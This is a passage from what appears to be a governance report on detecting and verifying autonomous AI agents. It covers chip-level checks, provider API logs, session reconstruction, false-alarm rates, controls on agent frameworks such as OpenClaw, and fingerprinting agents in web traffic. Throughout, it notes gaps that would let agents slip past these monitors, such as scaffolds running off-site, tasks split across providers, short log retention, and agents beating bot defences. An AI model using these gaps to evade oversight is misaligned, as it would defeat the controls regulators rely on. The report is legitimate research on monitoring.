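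A full system is still far off. *Fides* reports that Amodo Design has graded the 17 engineering projects that taps and replay require, and that only four are active. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it is unclear whether an optical signal split for a tap stays strong enough without amplification. Manufacturers would also have to produce enough taps that can handle a large cluster's traffic, and deliver them on time. Cankaya suggests starting with a demonstration that adds inference-only checks to an existing data centre. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, also urges engineers to develop kits for this purpose in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox.

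### An approved model in an agent loop

Even if these checks worked, they would restrict which models people run but not how people use them. Ansari warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference, and an agent built around an approved model is an obvious example.

Suppose the invoice agent uses an approved model in a data centre with every check in place. Its eight calls exchange a few kilobytes of text, far below any traffic limit. If the verifier reran one of the calls, the output would match, and a zero-knowledge proof of it would also be valid. Each call is a small, separate computation because the scaffold resends the necessary text every time. Wiping the memory between calls would only cause a delay, because the agent's notes are in a file on the firm's own computer.

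MIRI's system overview goes further and suggests that the recorded evidence could also show whether an operator runs only approved scaffolds and avoids forbidden uses. That could work for agents whose scaffold runs inside the monitored cluster. But the invoice agent's scaffold runs at the firm, where the taps can't record it, and the data centre receives only its requests. The checks would correctly confirm that an approved model answered all eight requests, so the agent would pass.

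## Inspecting hosting infrastructure and API logs

The provider that answered the invoice agent's eight requests also has a log of them, which contains far more information about the task than any measurement of the chips does. A verifier with access to the text could read the instruction, the list of tools and the result of each action. It is harder to tell from the log whether the agent was autonomous, because chat products now produce many of the same entries.

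### A ten-call session in the log

Suppose a bookshop has a scaffold that starts at 2 a.m. every day and uses a hosted model to reorder titles that are running low. It gives the model four tools: stock lookup, web search, code execution and email. One night's work takes ten calls.

| Call | Time | New in the request | Model's output | Would a chat product leave this too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00:00 | Instruction and four tool definitions | Look up the stock | Yes |
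| 2 | 02:00:08 | Stock list | Search for wholesale prices | Yes |
| 3 | 02:00:16 | Search results | Search again | Yes |
| 4 | 02:00:25 | Search results | Run code to compare prices | Yes |
| 5 | 02:00:33 | Error message | Run corrected code | Yes |
| 6 | 02:00:41 | Cheapest supplier for each title | Email an order to one wholesaler | Less often |
| 7 | 02:06:12 | "Sent" | Email an order to another wholesaler | Less often |
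| 8 | 02:06:20 | Notice that the email bounced | Search for another address | Less often |
| 9 | 02:06:29 | New address | Email the order again | Less often |
| 10 | 02:06:37 | "Sent" | Summary of the orders, with no tool request | Yes |

The provider also records which account made each call and how much computing the call used. *Beyond Training*, Ansari's September 2026 review of ways to govern models in use, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count input and output tokens for every request, with separate counts for text reused from earlier calls and for the model's internal reasoning. Because the scaffold resends the whole history with each request, a verifier who obtained only the tenth request could read every earlier step.

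Six of the ten rows would look much the same in a chat product that can search the web and run code. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) compared several products and found that the application, not the user, issued over 89% of the model calls in a research tool. Most calls in the chat product also came without a new user message, although its loops were shorter. A check that flagged several calls in a row without a user message would therefore flag a lot of ordinary chat.

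Calls 6 to 9 are better evidence, because the agent is contacting other businesses and, after the bounce, tries again without new instructions. The start time is better still. A single session at two in the morning could be a bookseller working late, but thirty in a month that all start at the same time of day, to the second, almost certainly come from a scheduler. The instruction itself doesn't show whether a person typed it or the scaffold inserted it, because either way it appears in the part of the request meant for the user's message.

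### Joining calls into sessions

In a real log, the ten calls from the session in the table would be scattered among millions of others. In *SMetric*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied two clusters that serve coding agents at Alibaba's model-hosting service. They explain that requests carry no session identifier and that a proxy may hide where a request came from. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

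Wang and colleagues nevertheless reconstructed sessions without reading any text. Their data contained a user ID, a turn number (how far into a session the request came) and the prompt, cut into blocks of 512 tokens with each block replaced by a hash. They treated request B as the continuation of request A if three conditions held:

- A and B came from the same user.
- B's turn number was one higher than A's.
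- B's sequence of hashes began with the whole of A's.

The bookshop's calls would meet these conditions, since each repeats the previous request and adds to it.

The two companies' accounts are compatible, because the companies needed the links for different purposes. Wang and colleagues wanted to distribute requests efficiently among servers, where a few wrong links do little harm. Their description of the method gives no error rate, which someone accused of running a forbidden agent could reasonably demand. The chain would probably also break when a scaffold replaces its history with a summary to save space, and one user ID may belong to a whole organisation.

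Wang and colleagues found that requests from the same agent framework open with a shared prompt template, so a provider could often recognise the framework. Agents that start other agents pass on some of their own context, which could help a provider connect the new sessions to the original one. Signatures could make a session's history more trustworthy. According to *Beyond Training*, Google's Gemini 3 service signs the model's tool requests and can reject a later call if a required signature is missing. This makes it harder for a customer to alter the record of those requests, but it doesn't show that the tool results are genuine.

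A company that runs the scaffold as well as the model has much better records. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions on the software platform GitHub, includes the starting event for 99.9% of its sessions. People started most sessions, for example by commenting or assigning the agent a problem to fix. About 2% began with a failed automatic test run or an alert. If the bookshop used such a service, the provider would have a record of the 02:00 timer and might not need to infer it.

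### Timing, length and parallel work

In an agent loop, the next request goes out as soon as the tool has finished. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces in which the typical gap between requests was close to zero for agent loops, compared with two to five seconds for interactive use. The difference is less clear in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 11.7 million requests over two weeks on a large platform for general-purpose agents. The median time from the start of one request to the start of the next was 8.3 seconds in automatic loops and 17 seconds when a user's message came in between. But a tenth of the automatic intervals were longer than 51 seconds, so a single interval is weak evidence of whether a request was automatic.

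The time of day is more informative. The platform's own automation started 36% of the tasks, and these were spread fairly evenly over day and night, while tasks started by users followed working hours. Of the repeated tasks, 88% belonged to groups that typically recurred every half hour or less.

A check for scheduled starts would still miss much of the longest work. The longest 1% of automatically started tasks had more than five minutes of activity, compared with more than 24 minutes for the longest 1% of tasks started by people. Some of those longer tasks may have included further messages from the user. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, how a task starts is separate from how independently it continues. Someone who gives an agent a large job may leave it unattended for longer than a scheduled task runs.

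Session length is a poor measure of unattended work. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed a day's traffic from a coding agent, a search agent and a small general-purpose agent. The sessions were idle for far longer than they were active, partly because users were thinking or had not yet approved something. A session open for nine hours might therefore contain ten minutes of activity.

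Parallel work is also hard to interpret. An account that runs 20 sessions at once may belong to one person with 20 agents or to an office with 20 employees. An agent can also split its work into branches without making simultaneous calls. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, only 0.2% of request pairs that branched from the same point overlapped in time.

### What the provider cannot see

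The bookshop's tools run on its own computer, so the provider's log records the model's request to send an email and the scaffold's reply, "sent", but not the email itself. The log would be identical if the scaffold were a test program that sent nothing. Similarly, Anthropic could not tell whether customers' agents had actually carried out financial trades. It also believes that many apparent data thefts in its sample were security evaluations.

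Approval is just as hard to establish. Five and a half minutes passed between calls 6 and 7, perhaps because the owner was awake and read the order before clicking to approve it, or perhaps because the mail server was slow. The log doesn't show which, so an inspector can't tell from it whether the first order was supervised. A short gap doesn't rule out human review either, since a person may review the results later in another program.

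A customer may also split one task among several accounts or providers, leaving only part of the evidence in each set of logs. To combine the parts, an investigator would need access to all the logs and a way to identify the same customer in each.

The customer often has the missing information. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to have them recorded. The records contain 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, about nine per prompt, and include what some agents' helpers did. With such a record from the bookshop, a verifier could probably tell whether anyone had approved the order. But the bookshop could edit the record or never make one.

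If the bookshop rented chips from a cloud company and ran an open-weight model on them, the host would have even less evidence. According to Ansari, cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection. These records can help identify training, but they contain no prompts or tool definitions, so an inspector could not use them to tell an agent from a chatbot running on the same chips.

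### Measurements of autonomy in real use

Anthropic studied how much autonomy people give agents using two samples, one of which was a random set of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. It couldn't link these calls to each other, so it had to analyse each one separately. Its model, Claude, read the context of each call and estimated whether a person was involved. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The bookshop's orders would probably be in that 0.8%.

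These estimates overstate human involvement. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's answers, the calls it classified as having no human involved were nearly always classified correctly, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. The 73% is an upper limit, so at least about 27% of the calls had no human involvement visible in the context, though reviews elsewhere would not have shown up. Human involvement was also less common in harder work. Some was present in 67% of calls in highly complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest. Because the sample consists of tool calls, an agent that makes hundreds of them counts for more than one that makes two. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

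The other sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. A limit of one hour without human input would have affected fewer than one turn in a thousand.

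Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent, and argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data give some support to the view that a person may be supervising an agent even when no one approves its actions.

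A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. Like the first, it includes only interactive sessions, in which a person is at least nominally present, so neither study would include an agent like the bookshop's, which starts on a timer with nobody there.

### A million false flags

In a hypothetical example, a provider has 100 million sessions to check, of which one in 10,000 involves a prohibited agent. Its detector catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sessions. The studies of agent traffic did not test a real detector.

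| | Sessions | Flagged by the first check | Still flagged after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 10,000 | 9,500 | 8,550 |
| Compliant | 99,990,000 | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | | 0.9% | 46% |

After the first check, more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 42 people a full year. For even half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.01%.

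The last column shows the effect of a hypothetical second check that catches 90% of the remaining violations and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining compliant sessions. It reduces the workload from a million cases to about 18,500 but misses another 950 violations. Nearly half the flags are now correct, which is enough to justify asking a customer for an explanation but not closing an account automatically.

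This assumes that the two checks fail independently. If they rely on the same log, both may wrongly flag a permitted overnight report that looks like a prohibited agent. If the second check wrongly flags 20% of the compliant sessions that the first one flagged, about 200,000 false flags remain, and only 4% of the flags left are correct. A second check helps most if it uses different evidence, such as the scaffold's log or an email provider's records.

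Watching an account for longer has the same limitation. A detector has about 30 chances a month to flag the bookshop's agent, but it may also flag a compliant business with a similar nightly job every time, for the same innocent reason. In that case, 30 flags are no better evidence of a violation than one.

The result also depends on what the rule forbids. If it banned every tool call without a human in the loop, violations would make up at least 27% of calls in Anthropic's sample. A detector with the same error rates, applied to individual calls, would then be right about 97% of the time. The regulator's main problem would be enforcing a rule that a large share of customers were breaking, perhaps without knowing it, rather than dealing with false flags.

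### Identifying customers and keeping records

A flag is only useful if the verifier can find out who was responsible. All four providers in *Beyond Training* authenticate accounts and can trace requests to them. Anthropic also collects identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances. Ansari distinguishes this from full "know your customer" checks, which require a bank, for instance, to establish who really owns and controls an account.

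President Biden's rescinded order on AI also took a step towards such checks for computing by requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Ansari describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim for large users of chips. Cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a regulatory limit, without inspecting the customer's data or code. This suits big training runs, but the bookshop's ten calls would use too little computing to approach any useful limit.

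Banks offer a more relevant precedent, because they already check customers and report suspicious payments across huge numbers of small transactions. *Beyond Training* notes that anti-money-laundering rules developed over thirty years and now cover more than 200 jurisdictions. They have survived evasion across borders only because countries built institutions to share information. Model providers have no comparable system, so a customer rejected by one can try another. Many businesses also use models through an intermediary's product, so the provider's customer may be the intermediary rather than the person running the agent.

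Records may also disappear before anyone asks for them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to provider documents that Ansari collected in May 2026. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. OpenAI also approves some customers for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of these logs. An inspector tipped off about the bookshop after five weeks might find only billing totals. With a zero-retention agreement, there might be no text to inspect even on the first day.

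Lawmakers could require providers to keep logs for longer, but the full text would include private letters, medical questions and trade secrets. A narrower rule could require providers to keep only the account, the time, the names of the tools and the hashes that Wang and colleagues used. Hashing would reduce a request of 70,000 tokens, the median length on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, to about 137 hashes. If an investigator later obtained the text from the customer, matching hashes would show that nobody had altered it. But if the customer had deleted the text, the investigator would have little more than a pattern of calls.

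Audits can protect privacy by reporting only totals. In its API study, Anthropic had Claude sort tool calls into groups of similar actions, and the system left out any group with too few calls or customers. This method works well for measuring how common a practice is but is much less useful for finding violators, because a rare prohibited use would fall into one of the small groups the system omits. An audit meant to enforce a rule would eventually have to identify individual accounts.

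A compromise is to inspect in stages. A first automated check could flag sessions using only times, tool names and token counts. Software inside the provider's systems would then read the text of the flagged sessions, and a person would read only those that it flagged too. In the example above, people would read about 18,500 of the 100 million sessions, though nearly 10,000 of those would be innocent. It is unclear whether existing privacy law would allow this. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and says the question is unresolved under the EU's data protection rules, among others.

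### How ready the methods are, and against whom

*Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in production. These include usage counts for each request, authenticated accounts and limits on how many requests a customer can make. The other five range from methods that providers could adopt within two to three years to metering power for individual requests, which has no working basis.

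A method rated "currently deployable" may not be reliable enough for a regulator, so Ansari also considered how each one would perform against different adversaries. He rated 13 of the 20 as adequate against users with few resources, six against moderately capable users, and three against highly capable ones. The bookshop would be in the first group, so the existing tools should give an inspector a reasonable start if the provider cooperates.

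Ansari rated no method as adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Seventeen were rated inadequate and three partial: proof from secure hardware of what is running, signatures on tool requests, and rate limits. Most of the methods depend on an honest provider, but a state that hosts its own models is the provider and could keep false logs or none.

These ratings are expert judgements, not test results. A second rater reassessed the readiness of seven of the 20 methods, gave the same rating on five and differed by one step on the other two. That is reasonable agreement on a very small sample. The second rater did not reassess the ratings against adversaries, which appear to be Ansari's alone.

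The conclusion about states is still convincing, because it follows from who controls the records. If anything, the partial rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari justifies it by arguing that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. That might be true of a state that wants to sell a service abroad, but a state that runs agents for its own agencies on its own chips doesn't need a platform that could limit it.

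## Controls on agent frameworks and tool connections

A provider's log records an agent's requests, but the approval setting, the timer and the fullest record of the agent's actions are in the scaffold. Few people need to write their own scaffold, so a regulator could try setting rules for the agent frameworks they use instead. In 2026, Anthropic limited the use of its subscriptions through outside agent software, and Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. These restrictions give some idea of how such rules might work in practice.

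### What a framework supplies

OpenClaw came out in November 2025. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology regulator, describes it as an autonomous personal assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. According to *基础入门*, a beginner's introduction from Tsinghua University Press, a program called the gateway runs on the user's computer and manages sessions, coordinates the tools, checks permissions and stores data. The user connects a model, which splits the job into steps and picks the tools. These include file operations, terminal commands, web browser control and scheduled tasks.

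If the bookshop used such a framework, its owner would provide little more than the instruction, the email account and access to the stock list. The framework would supply the timer that starts at 2 a.m., the loop that resends the history with each call, the interface to the four tools and a memory file where the agent could note that an email to a wholesaler had bounced. Many frameworks can also start sub-agents, so one agent could compare prices while another checked the stock.

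All of this runs on the shop's computer, where a regulator can't inspect it without the owner's help. But the software and some of the tools come from companies that a regulator can reach.

| Point of control | What the company could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code host, such as GitHub | Take down a framework's source code | Copies that people already have |
| Package registry, such as npm | Refuse versions that lack logging or approval steps | Changes that users make after installation |
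| Online tool or service | Require a login, keep a record and refuse requests | Tools on the user's own computer |
| App store | Reject agent apps that lack approval steps | Software that people install without the store |
| Cloud agent service | Log each run, end it after a set time or suspend the customer | Agents that run anywhere else |

Many tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server lists its tools in a fixed format, giving each tool's name, purpose and the inputs it needs. The agent's software passes this list to the model. When the model calls a tool, the software forwards the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

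A wholesaler that ran its own MCP server could require the bookshop to log in and could record every order. But an MCP server can also run on the bookshop's computer, and then no outside company handles the traffic. MCP is a published standard, so a regulator has no central operator to instruct. Researchers have proposed additions that would make these connections easier to control. Ansari's review, *Beyond Training*, cites one called MCPShield, which would add access control and cryptographic attestation of tools.

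### Possible controls and how to check them

Registration could apply to frameworks or to individual agents. A regulator could check a register of frameworks against the most downloaded packages, although a renamed copy would count as a new framework until someone recognized it. A register of agents would be much longer. An inspector could compare a firm's entries with its accounts at model providers, which would expose some undeclared agents but none that ran on the firm's own hardware. Either register would require developers to document information that many now omit. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 agent products, found that most developers shared little information about safety and evaluations.

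Mandatory logging is easier to check because outside companies hold some of the same records. For the bookshop's night of work, the log should contain ten model calls and three attempts to send an email. The model's provider can confirm the number of calls, and the email provider can confirm the number of attempts. If the shop handed over a log with seven calls, an inspector would know that it was incomplete. If the shop ran an open-weight model on its own computer, only the emails would have an independent record.

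Lawmakers could also require frameworks to pause for human approval before certain actions, such as payments. Some already offer this. Ansari reports that OpenAI's kit for building agents includes human approvals, and that all four providers he studied let customers restrict which actions an agent may take. To check compliance, a tester could install the published version, instruct an agent built with it to send an email and see whether it waits for approval. That test would confirm the default setting but not the one the bookshop uses.

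A limit on running time works best in a cloud agent service. The service can end a run when the time is up, and its billing records would show whether it did. On the bookshop's computer, the framework would have to enforce the limit, which the owner controls. A rule that agents must work in a sandbox has a similar problem. OpenAI offers a ready-made sandbox, but Ansari found that the other three providers leave customers to build their own, so an inspector would have to visit the customers.

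Removing a package from distribution is the simplest control to check, since anyone can see whether it is still available. The effect is harder to establish because installed copies keep working and open-source code spreads under other names. For example, OpenClaw is available through npm, and an npm package with a different name contains a copy of OpenClaw's documentation.

Ansari rated action permissions, sandboxing and off-switches against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of resources with four roles: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the user, and someone who retrains it. He rated action permissions as adequate against two of the 12, partly effective against four and inadequate against three, with the rest not applicable. For both sandboxing and off-switches, the numbers were two, five and two. He rated all three controls as inadequate against a highly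 capable adversary who retrains the model, but adds that controls on the provider's side may hold up better. A framework on the user's own computer lacks that advantage.

### Anthropic's limits on outside agent software

Anthropic charges Claude subscribers a fixed monthly price for use up to a limit, and charges API customers for what they use. Agents make the fixed price harder to sustain. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, whereas an autonomous coding agent can generate thousands of requests.

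In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside programs that posed as Claude Code to use subscriptions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that this disrupted work for users of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. On April 4 Anthropic extended the restriction to programs that didn't pose as Claude Code. Subscriptions no longer covered use through outside agent software "including OpenClaw", according to a company email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. Subscribers could still use such software by paying separately, which for some meant up to 50 times their previous monthly cost, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic was therefore restricting a discount, and it still allowed agents to run without human supervision at full price.

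The January block shows how a provider might recognise a framework. According to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026), an Anthropic engineer said that the programs posing as Claude Code created unusual traffic patterns and sent no telemetry (automatic reports on how the software is running). He gave these as reasons for the block because they made it harder to fix faults and help customers, but they would also help a provider identify the programs. They would be less useful against an agent that connects openly through the API, since it doesn't claim to be Claude Code and nobody expects it to send telemetry.

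The block also caused abuse filters to ban some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic later lifted the bans. The press reports don't include the number of accounts, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from them.

In May, Anthropic softened the April restriction, announcing that subscribers could use outside agent software again, with a separate monthly credit. It paused that plan on June 15, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that use through third-party apps still draws on the ordinary subscription limits. However, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications or routing requests through subscribers' accounts on their behalf, and states that Anthropic may enforce this without notice. It is hard to tell from the two pages exactly which outside software a subscriber may use, and an inspector enforcing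 a similar rule would need a clearer one.

Neither the press reports nor Anthropic's pages contain figures on what happened to agent use. There are signs that some of it moved elsewhere:

- After the January block, OpenCode quickly added support for ChatGPT subscriptions.
- In May, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free use of Codex, its coding agent, and some of Anthropic's critics claimed to be switching to it.
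- OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, a documentation page from June, still explains how to use Claude but also points users to subscription options from OpenAI, Qwen Cloud, MiniMax and Z.AI.

Higher prices probably deterred some people as well. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst reports that his assistant now costs $25 to $50 a day, which he calls unacceptable. He describes himself as a demanding user, so his bill doesn't show what the average user pays. To reduce agent use rather than just move it between companies, a regulator would need all the major providers to apply the same restriction.

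### Chinese restrictions on OpenClaw

In China the pressure came from the state, which was worried about security. On March 10, 2026, the national cyber emergency team warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). The team also noted that all the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation of OpenClaw.

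A day later, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that for some employees the ban also covered personal phones that used the company's network. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026).

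The public guidance was broader but milder. Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* reproduces advice from a security platform under China's industry ministry. It recommends that firms ban unapproved OpenClaw agents from their internal networks, keep complete logs, grant as few permissions as possible and require human approval for important operations. Employers would enforce these measures. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) describes further recommendations from later in March, which also addressed cloud providers and developers. Private use remained legal under all of this guidance.

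The authorities seem to have relied partly on the agencies and enterprises to report existing copies. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several had instructions to notify their superiors if they had already installed related apps, so that the apps could be checked for security and possibly removed. An employer can also inspect its own computers and network. An outside investigator can find some installations by scanning the internet, because a copy with default network settings may leave its control page open to the public, as Huanqiu explains in a warning to industrial firms. Such a scan would miss copies with safer settings.

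The accounts from March came too early to measure the effect on use, and they don't report how many copies were removed because of the notices. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* relays a security company's count of more than 135,000 exposed installations in February, and Shanghai Jian Qiao University's undated *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* gives more than 340,000. The second figure is worldwide, and the two counts may have used different methods, so the difference can't show whether use in Chinese state offices rose or fell.

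Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu launched adaptations of OpenClaw that run on Chinese models, and that Tencent announced three OpenClaw products on one day. A rule that named only OpenClaw might not cover these products. But a few large companies with known customers are much easier to regulate than a package that anyone can install, so the spread of commercial versions might help a Chinese regulator.

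### Do most users keep the default settings?

Opponents of framework controls can argue that frameworks are short, public, general-purpose code. Someone who wants a forbidden agent can write a basic loop or alter an existing one, and banning such loops would also restrict ordinary automation. Controlling a single framework would achieve even less. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that OpenClaw amplifies risks that all agentic systems share rather than introducing new kinds of risk.

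Supporters can reply that most people keep a product's default settings. The exposed OpenClaw installations are some evidence for this. According to the Shanghai notice, older versions accepted connections from other computers by default, so many of the owners had probably left a dangerous setting unchanged. Anthropic's study of Claude Code is further evidence, since new users mostly kept approvals on. But experienced users turned them off more often, and they probably give agents more work.

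Firms that build products on a framework may be even less likely to keep people involved. Most of the AutoGen applications that Cihon and colleagues examined never consulted the user, although the framework allows it.

A default can therefore prevent most violations and still fail to stop the people a verifier most wants to find. Suppose 100,000 people install a framework that used to run without approvals, and a new rule requires approvals to be on by default. Of these people, 1,000 are determined to run an unsupervised agent. If 90% of that group and 20% of everyone else switch approvals off, 20,700 agents will run unsupervised instead of 100,000, a reduction of 79%. However, 900 of the 1,000 determined users will still run unsupervised agents.

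This would burden the framework's developers very little and would be a good result for a rule meant to prevent accidents, but a poor one for a treaty or a criminal ban, where determined users matter most. An inspector who learned that the bookshop used an approved framework would still have to find out how the owner had set it up.

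## Recognising agents in web traffic

Websites hold evidence of agents' visits that doesn't depend on how a scaffold's owner has configured it. If a bookshop's agent opened a wholesaler's price list in a browser, for example, the wholesaler's server would record the visit, and the bookshop couldn't edit that record.

A verifier could try to learn from a visit whether the visitor was automated, whether a language model was directing it, and which model or product it was. A script that copies a product's price every hour is automated but isn't an agent, because it follows fixed steps. A site may also be sure that its visitor is an agent without knowing which company's model is directing it.

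### What a visit reveals

The site first receives the visitor's IP address, which shows what network the visit came from. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to test websites they had built. They found that 88% of the addresses used by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent belonged to data centres, which few human visitors connect from. For two other agents that also run in the cloud, the share was 1 to 2%. An agent running on someone's own computer uses that person's address.

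Next, the browser and the site agree on how to encrypt their connection. The browser's opening message lists the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of the list depend on the software. Detection tools reduce this message to a short code. But for most agents running on a user's computer, the most common code was one that ordinary browsers also produce, because the agents were controlling an ordinary browser. The list can also reflect the hardware. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that six agents fell into two groups by the method they listed first, probably because of the computers they ran on.

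Each page request also has headers that describe the browser, and agents often get these slightly wrong. In the same study, 93% of requests from AutoGen contained inconsistent information about which browser was in use, and 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, had combinations of headers that no real browser produces.

Once a page has loaded, a script on it can read the screen size, the fonts, the number of processor cores and often a flag that reveals automation software. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. Fayolle and colleagues independently found the same unusual combination.

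The script can also record clicks, scrolling and typing, and when they happen. People in the FP-Agent study typed much more slowly and less evenly than any agent. Browser Use left about 5 milliseconds between keystrokes. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome filled in whole fields at once by default, and when it did type, it left less than a millisecond between keystrokes. All the agents scrolled in jumps instead of smoothly.

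### Telling agents from people and from scripts

Three of the 2026 studies trained classifiers to identify a visitor from a fixed list that included humans.

| Study | Visitors | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents with 1,000 visits each; 56 students with 546 visits in all | Browser properties | F1 of 0.82 |
| | | Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | F1 above 0.999 |
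| Fayolle and colleagues | Six agents, three tools for scripting a browser, and the researchers themselves; 1,370 visits in all | IP address | 60% correct |
| | | Encryption message | 45% correct |
| | | Browser properties and headers | 93% correct |
| | | All of these | 99.3% correct |
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, 30 people and three web crawlers; 30 sessions for each agent and crawler | Encryption and connection settings | 77% correct |
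| | | Headers | 82% correct |
| | | Timing of requests | 86% correct |
| | | Behaviour on the page (agents and people only) | 100% correct |

A classifier's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of its flags that are correct and R is its detection rate. A perfect classifier scores 1.

Behaviour is the strongest evidence, but it takes time to accumulate. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, headers and connection settings were more useful than behaviour for the first few requests, and combining all the evidence gave an F1 of just over 0.6 after three requests. Fayolle and colleagues reached 99.3% without any behavioural data, which is encouraging for sites where visits are short.

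The human data in these experiments is much weaker. Kang and colleagues had participants use a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, and Fayolle and colleagues browsed from two of their own computers, so a classifier could have learned to recognise those machines rather than people. Kang and colleagues checked for this by removing the features most closely tied to a particular computer, and the combined classifier was still right every time. Wang and colleagues' participants used their own computers. None had the same browser fingerprint as an agent, but Wang and colleagues warn that such a match could easily occur outside the experiment.

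There were also too few people to establish a low false-alarm rate. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 30 human sessions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). The FP-Agent study tested its classifiers on a fifth of its data, or about 109 human visits. Even with no mistakes, the upper limit would be 2.7%, and the uncertainty is larger than that because the visits came from only 56 people.

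Defences already in use on real websites performed much worse. When Wang and colleagues tested the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites from unwanted traffic, it detected one of their seven agents. Their own classifier detected all seven, but it had been trained on hundreds of visits from each. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw got past every defence, including puzzles designed to stop bots, and so did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models they tried. A commercial service also has to avoid turning away customers, so it may tolerate more missed agents than a regulator would.

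It is less clear whether any of this evidence shows that a language model is producing the traffic. The crawlers in Kang and colleagues' study were easy to tell from agents because they didn't run the scripts on the page. Scripts that control a real browser are harder to tell from agents. Fayolle and colleagues' classifier recognised three tools for writing such scripts, but largely by how each tool sets up its browser, and some agents are built on the same tools.

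Pauses between actions are a more direct sign that a model is involved, because an agent has to wait for its model before it acts. AutoGen, which calls the model for each action, left the longest gaps in Kang and colleagues' study. But a simple script can also pause. In practice, a site would probably identify a model's involvement by recognising a known agent product.

### Identifying the product and the model

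AI agents that look alike in network traffic may behave differently on a web page. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents in Kang and colleagues' study had nearly identical headers and connection settings. The classifiers that used only headers or only connection settings never identified Gemini correctly, but mouse movements and keystrokes distinguished all three agents.

Identifying the model is harder, because many models can run in the same scaffold. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same scaffold and had them answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script recorded their actions, from which the researchers calculated 41 features, such as the average time between clicks and how far down a page the agent scrolled. A classifier using these features had an average F1 between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with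 about 0.07 for guessing. F1 scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. The method assumes that the visitor is an agent, so these scores don't reflect errors in telling agents from people.

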